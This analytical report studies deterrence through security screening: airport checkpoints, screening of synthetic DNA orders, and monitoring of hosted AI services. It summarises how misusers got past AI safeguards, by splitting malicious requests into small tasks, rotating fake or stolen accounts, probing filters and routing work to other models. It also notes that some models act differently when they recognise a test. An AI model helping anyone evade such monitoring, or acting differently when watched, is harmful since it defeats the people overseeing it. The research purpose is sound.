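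The $900 million is only half of what they attribute to preventing bombings. They assign the other half to deterrence and leave it out of the calculation. They also keep the yearly chance of an attempt at 15 per cent when they remove the checkpoint, which assumes that nobody new would try. They got that figure by rounding up from two attempts in 16 years, the shoe and underwear bombs. Both happened with security in place, so the figure doesn't measure how many people would have tried without it.

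A rough extension of their calculations shows how much this matters. It assigns the whole $1.8 billion cost to the checkpoint and counts both of the checkpoint's effects.

| Attempts if the checkpoint were removed | Yearly benefit of keeping it | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $131 million | 7 cents |
| Doubled | $520 million | 29 cents |
| Tripled | $910 million | 51 cents |

The checkpoint passes the 33-cent test if attempts would somewhat more than double without it, and fully pays for itself if they would rise more than fivefold. Nobody knows how much they would rise. Stewart and Mueller's case for cheaper screening is safer because it requires only that a less expensive checkpoint look equally forbidding. They point out that Australia and Denmark spend about half as much per passenger.

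The same gap affects Stewart and Mueller's estimate that air marshals return two cents per dollar spent. The estimate is strong evidence against relying on marshals to stop a bomb, but officials defend them mainly as a deterrent. Stewart and Mueller accept that highly visible measures such as dog teams may deter more than their detection rates suggest. According to GAO, DHS researchers studied in 2021 whether the dogs' deterrent effect could be measured, but GAO's account of the study gives no figure.

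### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Every passenger at an American airport has to go through a checkpoint, but a DNA buyer can choose a company that doesn't screen orders. A company that does screen them checks both the customer and the sequence, then either ships the order or refuses it and perhaps alerts the authorities.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium screen orders voluntarily. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, estimates that they hold 80 per cent of the world market, which implies that about one order in five goes unscreened. But a malicious buyer can choose his supplier, so market share may be a poor measure of his chances of avoiding screening. If only 40 large firms out of 200 screened, and they made 80 per cent of all sales, four in five companies would still ship his order unchecked.

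A proposal published in June 2026 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, therefore counts companies. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) sets targets for 2030:

- More than 80 per cent of companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA-making machines should screen both orders and customers.
- In realistic tests, 90 per cent of providers should recognise dangerous sequences.
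- A malicious buyer should not be able to tell easily which providers might let an order through.
- Legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and without much trouble.

The usual objection to partial coverage is that a buyer needs only one careless supplier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that a single underregulated company can become a loophole that defeats the system for everyone. The IFP proposal replies that this objection covers only denial, and that a buyer who can't tell which suppliers screen also risks an investigation and may give up. Its main example is LoJack, the hidden car tracker, which deterred thieves who stole repeatedly and whom police could follow. A DNA buyer, by contrast, may need to succeed only once, and a refused order doesn't lead police to him unless somebody reports it.

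### The Markov-chain model behind the 80 per cent target

The coverage target draws on a model that the proposal's authors built in 2025 with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. It is a Markov chain, in which a person moves from one state to the next with probabilities that depend only on where he is now. The would-be buyer goes through these steps:

1. Before he reaches any provider, he may be deterred, or the police may stop him.
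2. If he goes ahead, he gets the DNA if he identifies a provider that doesn't screen, happens to pick one, or picks one whose screening fails.
3. If a provider catches the order, it may report him to the police.
4. If he has failed but is neither arrested nor discouraged, he returns to the second step and tries again.

According to the proposal, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60 per cent. The proposal presents 80 per cent as a target, not as a threshold for any sudden change. It also concludes that coverage, effectiveness and ambiguity are all necessary, because a buyer can get through if any one of them fails.

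Outsiders can't easily check these results. The model is available only on request, and its published description omits the probabilities for each step. Some of the tests behind the claim that current screening is inadequate are also unpublished, both to avoid revealing weaknesses and to preserve the ambiguity that the proposal recommends. The authors have expertise in the subject but also an interest in the conclusion, because they work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, including a company that develops screening tools.

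### A simplified version

This example uses the proposal's targets but is not Casagrande's model. Suppose 80 per cent of providers screen orders, and each provider that screens catches a dangerous order 90 per cent of the time. A buyer who picks a provider at random then gets a dangerous order filled with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 per cent.

Now let him retry as often as he likes, but suppose that after each refusal there is a 50 per cent chance that he stops, through either arrest or discouragement. If p is his chance on each order and s the chance that he stops after a refusal, he eventually succeeds with probability:

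**p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − s)] = 0.28 / (1 − 0.72 × 0.5) = 44 per cent**

An attacker who can identify a DNA provider that doesn't screen orders is certain to succeed. Even a 30 per cent chance of identifying one before his first order raises his overall chance of success from 44 to 61 per cent.

| Share of providers that screen | One random order passes | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
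| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 90% | 19% | 32% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

The table reproduces the proposal's main finding. Raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent lowers the buyer's chance by only five percentage points, while going from 80 to 90 per cent lowers it by 12. The difference arises because he might stop after each refusal, and he meets more refusals when coverage is high.

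The result depends heavily on s, the chance that a refusal stops the buyer, and there are no data on it. At 80 per cent coverage, he has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if one refusal in ten stops him, and a 30 per cent chance if nine in ten do. Providers can raise s by reporting refused orders and sharing information about suspicious customers, so that a buyer can't start afresh with each company.

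These figures all describe someone who has already placed an order, so they don't measure deterrence before the first attempt. If a refusal has no consequences, L is zero, and only his costs can put a buyer off, even when the risk of refusal is 72 per cent. The proposal gives $70 to $210 as the typical price of a gene-length order, which is little for someone planning a catastrophe. If he expects a refusal to bring an investigation, L is much larger, and the same 72 per cent risk could keep most people from trying. Covert tests of DNA providers can't show which of these beliefs real buyers hold, for the same reason that airport tests can't.

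### Who would still get through

According to *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a staff paper from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, no screening system is likely to stop sophisticated states or groups, because they could make the DNA themselves. Screening would work best against accidental orders and unsophisticated people who try to buy dangerous material directly. The paper is not an official position of the commission.

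The IFP proposal disputes part of this, arguing that long, accurate DNA is hard to make without a specialist company. But an attacker who never orders from a provider faces none of the risks in the second and third steps of the model, so neither ambiguity nor coverage can deter him. Each document could be right about different attackers. If so, the value of screening depends on how many attackers need a supplier.

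According to the proposal, AI will probably increase the number of people with modest skills who could attempt such work. The evidence so far is mixed. Sentinel Bio helped to fund an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices, some of whom had access to language models from mid-2025. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but novices with access to them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Screening becomes more useful if AI mainly helps people who still have to buy their DNA, but less useful if it also helps them disguise an order or do without a supplier.

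Sentinel Bio has since become more cautious. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own because of recent technical advances, and that AI agents may make many current methods inadequate unless developers update them. They remain optimistic about new tools but accept that screening could prove less robust than they had hoped.

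### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening, replacing a 2024 framework that let suppliers vouch for themselves. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

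To qualify, suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test them covertly. Grantees who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The reports and records matter for deterrence because a refused buyer risks being reported and an order that got through is easier to trace.

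The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A malicious buyer is unlikely to be spending a federal grant, so the rules affect him mainly if suppliers decide to screen everyone. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, says that the biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes they will, that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that benchtop machines already in use are exempt, and that Drew Endy of Stanford doubts NIST will have enough money for the work. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening further, and NTI wants legislators to merge them into a law covering all suppliers.

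Certification may also reduce the ambiguity that the IFP proposal calls for. Grantees have to know which suppliers are certified, and if the list were public, everyone else could know too. Suppose 70 per cent of suppliers are listed and another 10 per cent screen but are unlisted. A buyer who chooses at random among the unlisted suppliers has a 70 per cent chance of getting his order, compared with 28 per cent if he had no list. A law covering every supplier would largely remove this problem within the United States, because a supplier's absence from the list would no longer suggest that it doesn't screen.

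Plans in Europe were less advanced when the proposal appeared in June, and neither the EU nor Britain had put a mandate into effect. The EU's proposed Biotech Act included screening as a security measure in a package that otherwise mostly reduces regulation. The British government had named mandatory screening as a priority in 2025. The proposal cites an estimate that Britain would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, but this figure depends on how many pandemics the analysts assume screening would prevent.

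American rules may have some influence abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. The IFP proposal describes a German provider that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

About 25 per cent of companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, 11 per cent are in the EU and 33 per cent are in China. If every US and EU provider screened and nobody else did, coverage would be 36 per cent, and the buyer in the illustration would eventually succeed 81 per cent of the time. Adding every Chinese provider would raise coverage to 69 per cent and lower his chance of success to 55 per cent. Voluntary screening elsewhere would lower his chance in both cases. However, these estimates assume that he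 picks a company at random, and he can look up which countries require screening.

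## How misusers of AI systems have responded to monitoring

The developer of a hosted AI model, which runs on the developer's computers and answers requests over the internet, often learns what a user does after a refusal, whereas a company that refuses a DNA order seldom does. The user's next attempt may come from the same account a minute later. Developers describe some of these attempts in public reports on misuse. The reports cover people who went ahead and got caught, so they are better evidence of how offenders evade monitoring than of how many it deters.

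### What developers watch and what they do about it

Monitoring starts with *classifiers*, programs that check requests and answers for signs of prohibited use. Some act immediately. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has safeguards on its most capable models that block requests for help with ransomware or mass data theft. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Google similarly combines classifiers with protections inside the model for Gemini, and it disables malicious accounts.

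Human investigators look at the wider pattern of a user's activity. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they get their leads from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who is behind it, and then ban the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a lead from a competitor. OpenAI had noticed banned users returning to its own service, and its tip led Anthropic to a covert political campaign in Kenya.

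A ban is usually the heaviest penalty a developer can impose, but developers also pass information to the authorities. OpenAI did so in October 2026 after banning accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Such reports could lead to prosecution, but none of Anthropic's case studies ends with an arrest, and many of the users in them appear to have worked for the governments that would have had to prosecute them.

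Anthropic also checks some users' identities. If it sees signs that somebody is reselling access, or using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. Security professionals whose work resembles an attacker's can use a separate verification programme. Anthropic wants to go further in biology, where the same request might come from a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme. It has concluded that classifiers can't reliably tell the two apart, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users.

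Monitoring is less complete on some services, which give access to a model on the condition that nobody stores the content of the exchanges. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators have much less to examine afterwards.

### What users know about the monitoring

Developers publicly disclose that they monitor use. Their usage policies list forbidden uses, such as designing weapons or secretly profiling dissidents, and their threat reports describe people they have caught. OpenAI began publishing such reports in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

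Anthropic and OpenAI withhold most of what would help someone avoid detection. Anthropic often writes that it has built new detection methods around an operation's "behavioral signatures" without saying what those are. In its biology cases, it also withholds the countries, the institutions and most of the techniques, partly to protect scientists who may have meant no harm. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned in the Russian and Iranian cases, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

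This is strategic ambiguity, but users can reduce it by probing. A user whose request is blocked knows at once that he has crossed a line, and he can try again with almost no effort. Anthropic describes an AI company that wanted to extract Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps a model works through before it answers, to train its own model. The company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Nearly all of them failed, but it used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A terrorist on a trial flight, by contrast, learns about only one checkpoint on one day.

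Investigations are harder to probe than filters. A user who gets an answer can't tell whether somebody will later read the exchange and connect it with his other accounts. If monitoring deters people through uncertainty, it probably does so more through these delayed reviews than through filters, whose results users see immediately.

Developers sometimes publish how well a defence works. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports results that OpenAI released in November 2026 from its own tests with automated attackers. One way of recovering a model's hidden reasoning succeeded in 54 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra, but in only 0.2 per cent against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Publishing such a result makes sense as deterrence by denial, because it shows attackers that they are likely to fail. OpenAI also said that it was acting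 every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in copying campaigns. The new model was only three days old, so the number of accounts cannot show whether the announcement deterred anyone.

### Users who gave up on the best-guarded models

The clearest case of an actor abandoning a target is Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer known abroad as Z.ai. In mid-2026 it tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, through *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is a standard technique, but Anthropic forbids outsiders to copy its models this way. According to Anthropic, its safeguards foiled Zhipu's attempts until the company gave up on Fable. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

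This is both deterrence by denial and displacement, and the record is unusual because it includes the attacker's motive. It doesn't support the case for a weak check, though, because Zhipu gave up after the safeguards had repeatedly blocked it. Its estimate of the risk came from experience of a strong defence.

Anthropic thinks that its safeguards limited a researcher who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Over several weeks in 2026, this researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic thinks the researcher used these models because classifiers on its stronger ones block such work, and it judges that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help. This explanation is plausible, but the researcher may have chosen them for other reasons, such as price. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards reduced what the researcher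 gained from Claude but didn't stop the project.

Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's report, a distillation case, involved Fable or the company's even more capable Mythos models. Strong safeguards could be keeping misusers away. But the general public also has no access to Mythos, and a criminal whose scheme works on a cheaper model has no reason to try a better one.

### Users who came back

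Other users returned soon after being banned. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. They banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and informed the authorities. The operator regained access within days and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

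Large organisations prepare for bans. The biggest copying campaign Anthropic has measured, which it attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A single person can do the same with fewer accounts. One man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic said after banning him that it expected him to try again.

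OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably from Russia. In August 2026, OpenAI banned existing accounts and blocked new registrations in its action against a scam network in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

Some attackers avoid the penalty by using somebody else's account. An *API key* is a code that lets a customer's software use a model, with the use charged to that customer. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys while breaking into the systems of European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. He got inside at least 14 of his 42 targets. Anthropic points out that stolen keys hide the attacker, because the activity appears to come from the rightful owner. They also make the attacker harder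 to punish, because a developer that cuts off the key mainly inconveniences the victim of the theft.

Identity checks should make it harder to come back, but they will not stop everyone. The same report describes a criminal group with automated methods for getting past the identity checks of financial exchanges and online marketplaces.

### Users who changed the request

After a refusal, many users adjusted what they asked for. The table gives five cases from Anthropic's 2026 report.

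| User | What the safeguards stopped | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources |
| Seller of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia | Requests that included a defamatory dossier | Negotiated milder wording and kept building |
| User linked to a police academy in China | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Asked again and got guidance that named ten private citizens |
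| Iranian malware developer | Nine of ten openly malicious requests | Divided the work into small, harmless-looking tasks |
| Operator of the biology platform | Help with dangerous virus research | Sent such requests to another company's model |

Only the propagandist clearly reduced his aims, and even he continued the rest of his work. He resembles the computer intruders who shortened their visits after seeing a warning banner. The others kept their aims and looked for a different way to achieve them. These five are a biased sample because Anthropic investigates people who persist. Someone who asked one dangerous question, was refused and never returned would not have become a case study.

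A weapons group in northern Yemen was even more persistent. It was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and the safeguards blocked many of its requests. The group hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the plan. When a test rocket apparently failed, the engineers returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

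Yet some users were open about their work. Propagandists for Iranian state bodies hid their location, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Iran, but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had used ChatGPT to write internal reports that referred to its front organisation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts used to polish work reports that revealed the users' own concerns about operational security.

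People who expected an investigator to read their conversations probably would not have written this way. The Iranians took precautions against the block on their country, which they knew about, but took few against monitoring once they had access. Either they thought they were unlikely to be caught, or they thought a ban would matter little. Two years of public threat reports had evidently not changed their minds. But careless users are easier to catch, so the reports probably underrepresent those who take monitoring seriously.

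### Several services and private machines

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that misusers seldom limit their activity to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. There is often a simpler explanation for this than displacement by monitoring.

Anthropic's report describes a biology platform that sent sensitive requests to another company's model because Claude would refuse them. Its developers had an automated test that failed if such a request reached Claude. The report also describes a Chinese app studio that used several companies' models to run more than 20 deceptive dating apps because each model was good at something different. Claude wrote the conversations for more than 4,700 fake profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026, while other models edited pictures and suggested short replies.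 Every exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so the studio had little need to avoid Claude's safeguards.

Attackers can escape a developer's monitoring completely by running a model on their own machines. They usually have to use a model that anyone can download, and these lag behind the best hosted models. A consultant working for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's use of Claude for design work but did not stop the surveillance system. A Chinese military researcher connected software he had built with Claude to a model on an internal network, and the Yemeni group had built simulation tools that worked offline.

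These cases don't necessarily show attackers avoiding monitoring, because an intelligence service has good reasons not to send intercepted calls to a foreign company, whether or not that company looks for misuse. They show more clearly that monitoring can come too late. The model's developer can interrupt an attacker who is still building his tools on a hosted model, but it can't take back the finished software.

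### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspected of working for a state had used Claude to run much of a spying operation. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to standard software for breaking into networks. Guru and colleagues describe how the AI scanned the targets' systems, exploited a weakness in a web server, collected passwords and keys, and used them to move further into the network. People set the goals and directed the final theft of data. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

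Guru and colleagues rate misusers from 0 to 100 according to the threat they pose, how much the AI could help them, and the harm they do or could do. This group scored 100. It used 30 recognised attack techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users each used at least as many, but this group had automated the steps between techniques.

The group went ahead even though Anthropic's rules forbade such use and the company had already reported on other offenders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion scheme that also relied on Claude Code. Unless the espionage had already begun by then, its operators could have read that Anthropic was catching people who used the same tool for crime.

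A state-backed group has little reason to fear a ban. It risks losing some accounts and perhaps the secrecy of its methods, but it could gain access to foreign government networks before anyone notices. Monitoring did interrupt this campaign, but only after the group had broken into several targets.

The publicity did not deter everyone else. By September 2026 Anthropic was finding the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from spies to lone activists, partly because free software now provides much of the automation. In one case, a Russian espionage operation planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its operators used AI at every stage, and had AI agents test their malicious software against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it.

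These cases show that known monitoring does not deter every capable state group, but they can't show how many others decided against using a hosted model, perhaps to avoid giving an American company a record of their targets.

### Why bans cannot measure deterrence

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of users they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. They conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

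Successful deterrence could produce the same figures. Suppose there are 100 misusers in the first half, of whom 33 are medium risk or higher and 67 are low risk. If monitoring then persuades 41 of the low-risk misusers to give up and affects nobody else, 33 of the remaining 59, or 56 per cent, are medium risk or higher. A rising share of higher-risk misusers could therefore mean that the threat is growing, that detection is improving, or that low-risk misusers are leaving. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts they had enough detail about, so their sample can't show how the total number of misusers changed.

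Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret because the number of accounts can differ from the number of people using them. If 100 offenders have one account each, a developer that catches them all bans 100 accounts. If 80 of them give up and the other 20 each go through 29 accounts, as the man in Bangladesh did, the number of bans rises to 580 even though most of the offenders have gone. Ban counts can also understate the number of people involved. Anthropic found one account being used to resell access to more than a dozen unrelated customers.

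Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. This growth doesn't prove that monitoring has failed. AI models became much more capable and more widely used over the same period, so misuse would probably have grown under any system of monitoring. Judging the effect of monitoring would require an estimate of how much faster misuse would have grown without it.

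Neither Guru and colleagues nor Anthropic's 2026 report tries to answer that question. Neither source compares users who knew about the monitoring with users who didn't, or includes interviews with banned users about the risk they had expected. A developer could run part of the test itself. When a classifier blocks a request, the developer could randomly show the user either a plain refusal or a refusal that adds that an investigator may review their account. It could then count how many users in each group rephrased the request, stopped or opened a new account.

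A sterner notice in such an experiment might frighten lawful users too. The experiment would still miss people who moved to a competitor, unless the companies pooled their records, and anyone whom the monitoring had already deterred from making a first request. To learn about this last group, researchers would have to survey or interview potential offenders, or study what they tell each other on criminal forums, as researchers did after police set up fake booter sites.

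### AI agents under observation

Developers also monitor AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, for misbehaviour of their own. Published evaluations have found that some models act differently when they identify a situation as a test. This isn't yet evidence of deterrence, because a model may have learned in training to answer cautiously when a prompt looks like a test, without estimating the chance or consequences of getting caught. A model might also behave worse in an obvious test because nothing it does there can hurt anyone. To demonstrate deterrence, researchers would have to keep the task the same, vary only what they tell the model about the likelihood and consequences of detection, and find that violations fall as the stated risk rises. The Danish tax experiment did this with people by putting different audit probabilities in its letters.

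## The attacker's decision applied to AI monitoring

We can use the expected-utility rule to suggest when AI monitoring ought to deter people, though we can't tell from counts of banned accounts how many it does deter. An airport checkpoint that often misses threats might still deter an attacker because failure there has such severe consequences. Failure on an AI service usually has much milder consequences.

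### How AI services differ from airports and DNA suppliers

| | Airport checkpoint | DNA order | Hosted AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failed attempt | Arrest and loss of the weapon | Time, and perhaps a report to the police | A refusal, and perhaps the account |
| What the defender knows about him | He is there in person, with a ticket | A delivery address, and a customer check at some suppliers | Often little more than an email address, phone number or payment card |
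| Cost of probing | A flight | An order and a wait | A few seconds |
| Unmonitored substitute | Other targets, though few like an airliner | Suppliers that don't screen | Models he can download |
| Tracing afterwards | Usually possible, but no threat to a suicide attacker | Possible if the supplier keeps records | Possible if the developer keeps records and somebody knows where to look |

A banned AI user can try again with a new account, unlike a man caught with a bomb at an airport. On many online platforms, the main obstacle to opening an account is needing a working phone number to receive a text message. Sellers of fake accounts will handle that step for a fee. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average fee in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, but $3.24 in Australia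 and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo-ID rules.

Those prices are for online platforms in general, and prices for AI services may be higher. The fake verifications also fail fairly often. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts worked with one big seller and over 90 per cent with another.

DNA suppliers fall between airports and AI services. A buyer has to give an address where he can collect the parcel, and an address is harder to replace than an email account. But IFP points out that without good records, investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA even to its manufacturer.

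### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a developer detects each attempt at misuse with probability d. When it detects one, it identifies the person behind the account with probability i. If it doesn't identify him, it bans the account and he tries again with a new one.

Each attempt then ends in one of three ways. He succeeds with probability 1 − d, the developer identifies him with probability di, or he returns to where he started with probability d(1 − i). Since the last outcome only postpones the result, his eventual fate depends on the relative size of the other two:

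**chance of being identified before succeeding = di / (1 − d + di)**

| Chance of detecting each attempt (d) | i = 1% | i = 10% | i = 50% | i = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 3% | 5% |
| 50% | 1% | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 95% | 16% | 66% | 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 50% | 91% | 98% | 99% |

A developer that detects 95 per cent of attempts does far better than the American checkpoints of 2015, which reportedly caught about 5 per cent. But if it identifies only one in a hundred of the users it detects, 84 per cent of misusers eventually succeed. If it identifies one in ten, 34 per cent do.

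If it never identifies anyone, all the attackers eventually succeed, after an average of 20 attempts and 19 bans. At the American price for a phone verification, replacing 19 accounts costs about $5, or about $24 if only 21 per cent of the verifications work. Bans without identification therefore mostly add expense and work. That can stop a bored teenager, and enough bans would wear down almost anyone. At 99.9 per cent detection, an attacker would need 1,000 attempts on average, or about a week of round-the-clock work at ten minutes each.

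Under the expected-utility rule, if retries are free, an attacker goes ahead when L/B, his loss from being identified divided by his gain from success, is below (1 − d)/(di), where d is the chance that an attempt is detected and i is the chance that a detected attacker is identified. If B is 10 and d is 95 per cent, the monitoring deters people whose L is above about 53 when i is 1 per cent, and above about 5 when i is 10 per cent. If d is 5 per cent and i is 10 per cent, L has to exceed 1,900. Good identification can't make up for poor detection, because a developer that detects 5 per cent of attempts will identify only 5 per cent of misusers even if it identifies everyone it detects.

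The formula assumes that every undetected attempt succeeds and that nobody traces the user later. If investigators traced one in five successful misusers, the 16 per cent in the table would rise to 33 per cent. The formula also assumes that the user learns nothing from failed attempts. With i at 10 per cent, a user who already knew enough about the filters to cut d from 95 to 80 per cent would face a 29 per cent chance of identification instead of 66 per cent.

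A long project is riskier than the formula implies. Someone who needs 100 separate successes, each with the 0.5 per cent risk in the table's top row, has a 41 per cent chance of being identified. This assumes the 100 tasks are independent, which they rarely are, but weak monitoring is still a greater threat to a month of work than to a single question.

Some misuse is also visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request for expert data analysis that looks innocent by itself, but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

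### Identification without a penalty

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The companies bought access from resellers that replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers.

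But Anthropic eventually identified those responsible. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. In the formula, i was high for the campaign as a whole even though it was low for each account.

Even so, being named seems to have done the companies little harm. Anthropic already refused to sell to them, and it had no power to punish anyone in China. The larger campaign it attributes to Alibaba ran from May to July, after the February announcement had shown that such campaigns could be traced. Identification deters only if L is large, and usually someone other than the developer has to impose a penalty that large.

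For violent crime, that would normally be the police. On 10 February 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself (CP24, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. OpenAI's vice-president for global policy told the Canadian government in a letter that an automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had then looked at it (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers did not refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

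The shooter also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the police had released her name. Monitoring that is meant to deter has to start from an account and identify the unknown person behind it early enough to intervene.

O'Leary writes that under its current rules, OpenAI would refer the first account to the police. A referral might have led to an intervention, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the killings. The threat of a referral is less likely to have deterred somebody prepared to die. The strongest argument for referrals in such cases is that they give the police a chance to stop the attacker.

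### Models that nobody monitors

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so a user can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't ban him or withdraw the model. If it works nearly as well as a hosted model, an attacker has little reason to risk being caught on the hosted one. With B at 10, L at 1 and no preparation costs, a downloaded model worth 9 to him lowers the highest risk of being caught that he will accept on the hosted model from 91 to 9 per cent. A small risk is then enough to deter him from using the hosted model, but he carries out the same attack with the downloaded one.

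How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and the estimates vary with the date and the task.

| Measurement | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, bases the general figure on an index that combines many tests. The average gap in 2026 was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, the true lag could be closer to eight months.

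The figure from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes from tests of particular skills and of attacks on simulated networks. On 70 short tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with a closed model.

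These lags are averages, and the gap is much larger on some tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The best closed models turned an average of 20 into exploits that let an attacker run any code. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, managed none. In the simulated network attack, it finished one attempt in ten, while the two best closed models finished six and seven in ten. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying either task.

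In July 2026, an attacker who needed a working Chrome exploit and couldn't write one himself had good reason to use a closed model, so its developer had a chance to deter him. An attacker who wanted to break into a small, badly defended network could instead use a downloadable model, though an unreliable one.

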